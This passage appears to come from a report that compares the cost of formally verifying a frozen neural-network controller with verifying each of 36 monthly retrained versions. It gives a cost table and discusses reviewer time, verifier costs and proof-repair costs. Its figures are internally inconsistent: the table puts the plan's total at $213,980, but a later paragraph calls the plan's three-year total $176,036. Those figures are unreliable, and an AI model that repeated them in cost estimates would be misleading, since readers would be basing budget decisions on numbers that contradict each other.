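| Total | $101,055 | $213,980 | $1,012,980 |
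| Cost per verified version | $101,055 | $5,944 | $28,138 |
| Cost per month of use | $2,807 | $5,944 | $28,138 |

Under the plan, guaranteeing one version costs about a seventeenth as much as guaranteeing the frozen network, because the company spreads the work on the specification over 36 versions. But each guarantee is needed for only a month, so the cost per month roughly doubles. The extra $112,925 is about $3,200 for each of the 35 retrainings. Retraining is worthwhile only if the improvement is worth more than this plus the cost of the new data and training.

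For a small controller, verifier runs would cost about $36 of the plan's three-year total of $176,036, so faster verifiers would save little. The total depends much more on how long people spend on each release, and the 16-hour figure applies only if the proof succeeds. If the verifier finds a counterexample, engineers have to spend more time on that version, which delays the improvement, but the company can keep the previous version in service.

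The interviewees who advised verifying only frozen code were thinking of proofs that people have to repair. If each monthly change to a program needed one person-month of repair, 35 changes would cost about $583,000, more than ten times the cost of the review work in the plan. AI agents have probably reduced that figure a lot since the interviews. For a network, the advice still makes sense when each update also changes what the network is supposed to do, because the manufacturer then has to redo the specification and probably the approval. When the property being proved stays the same, the manufacturer can make it a fixed condition for release and could write it into the change plan alongside the tests.
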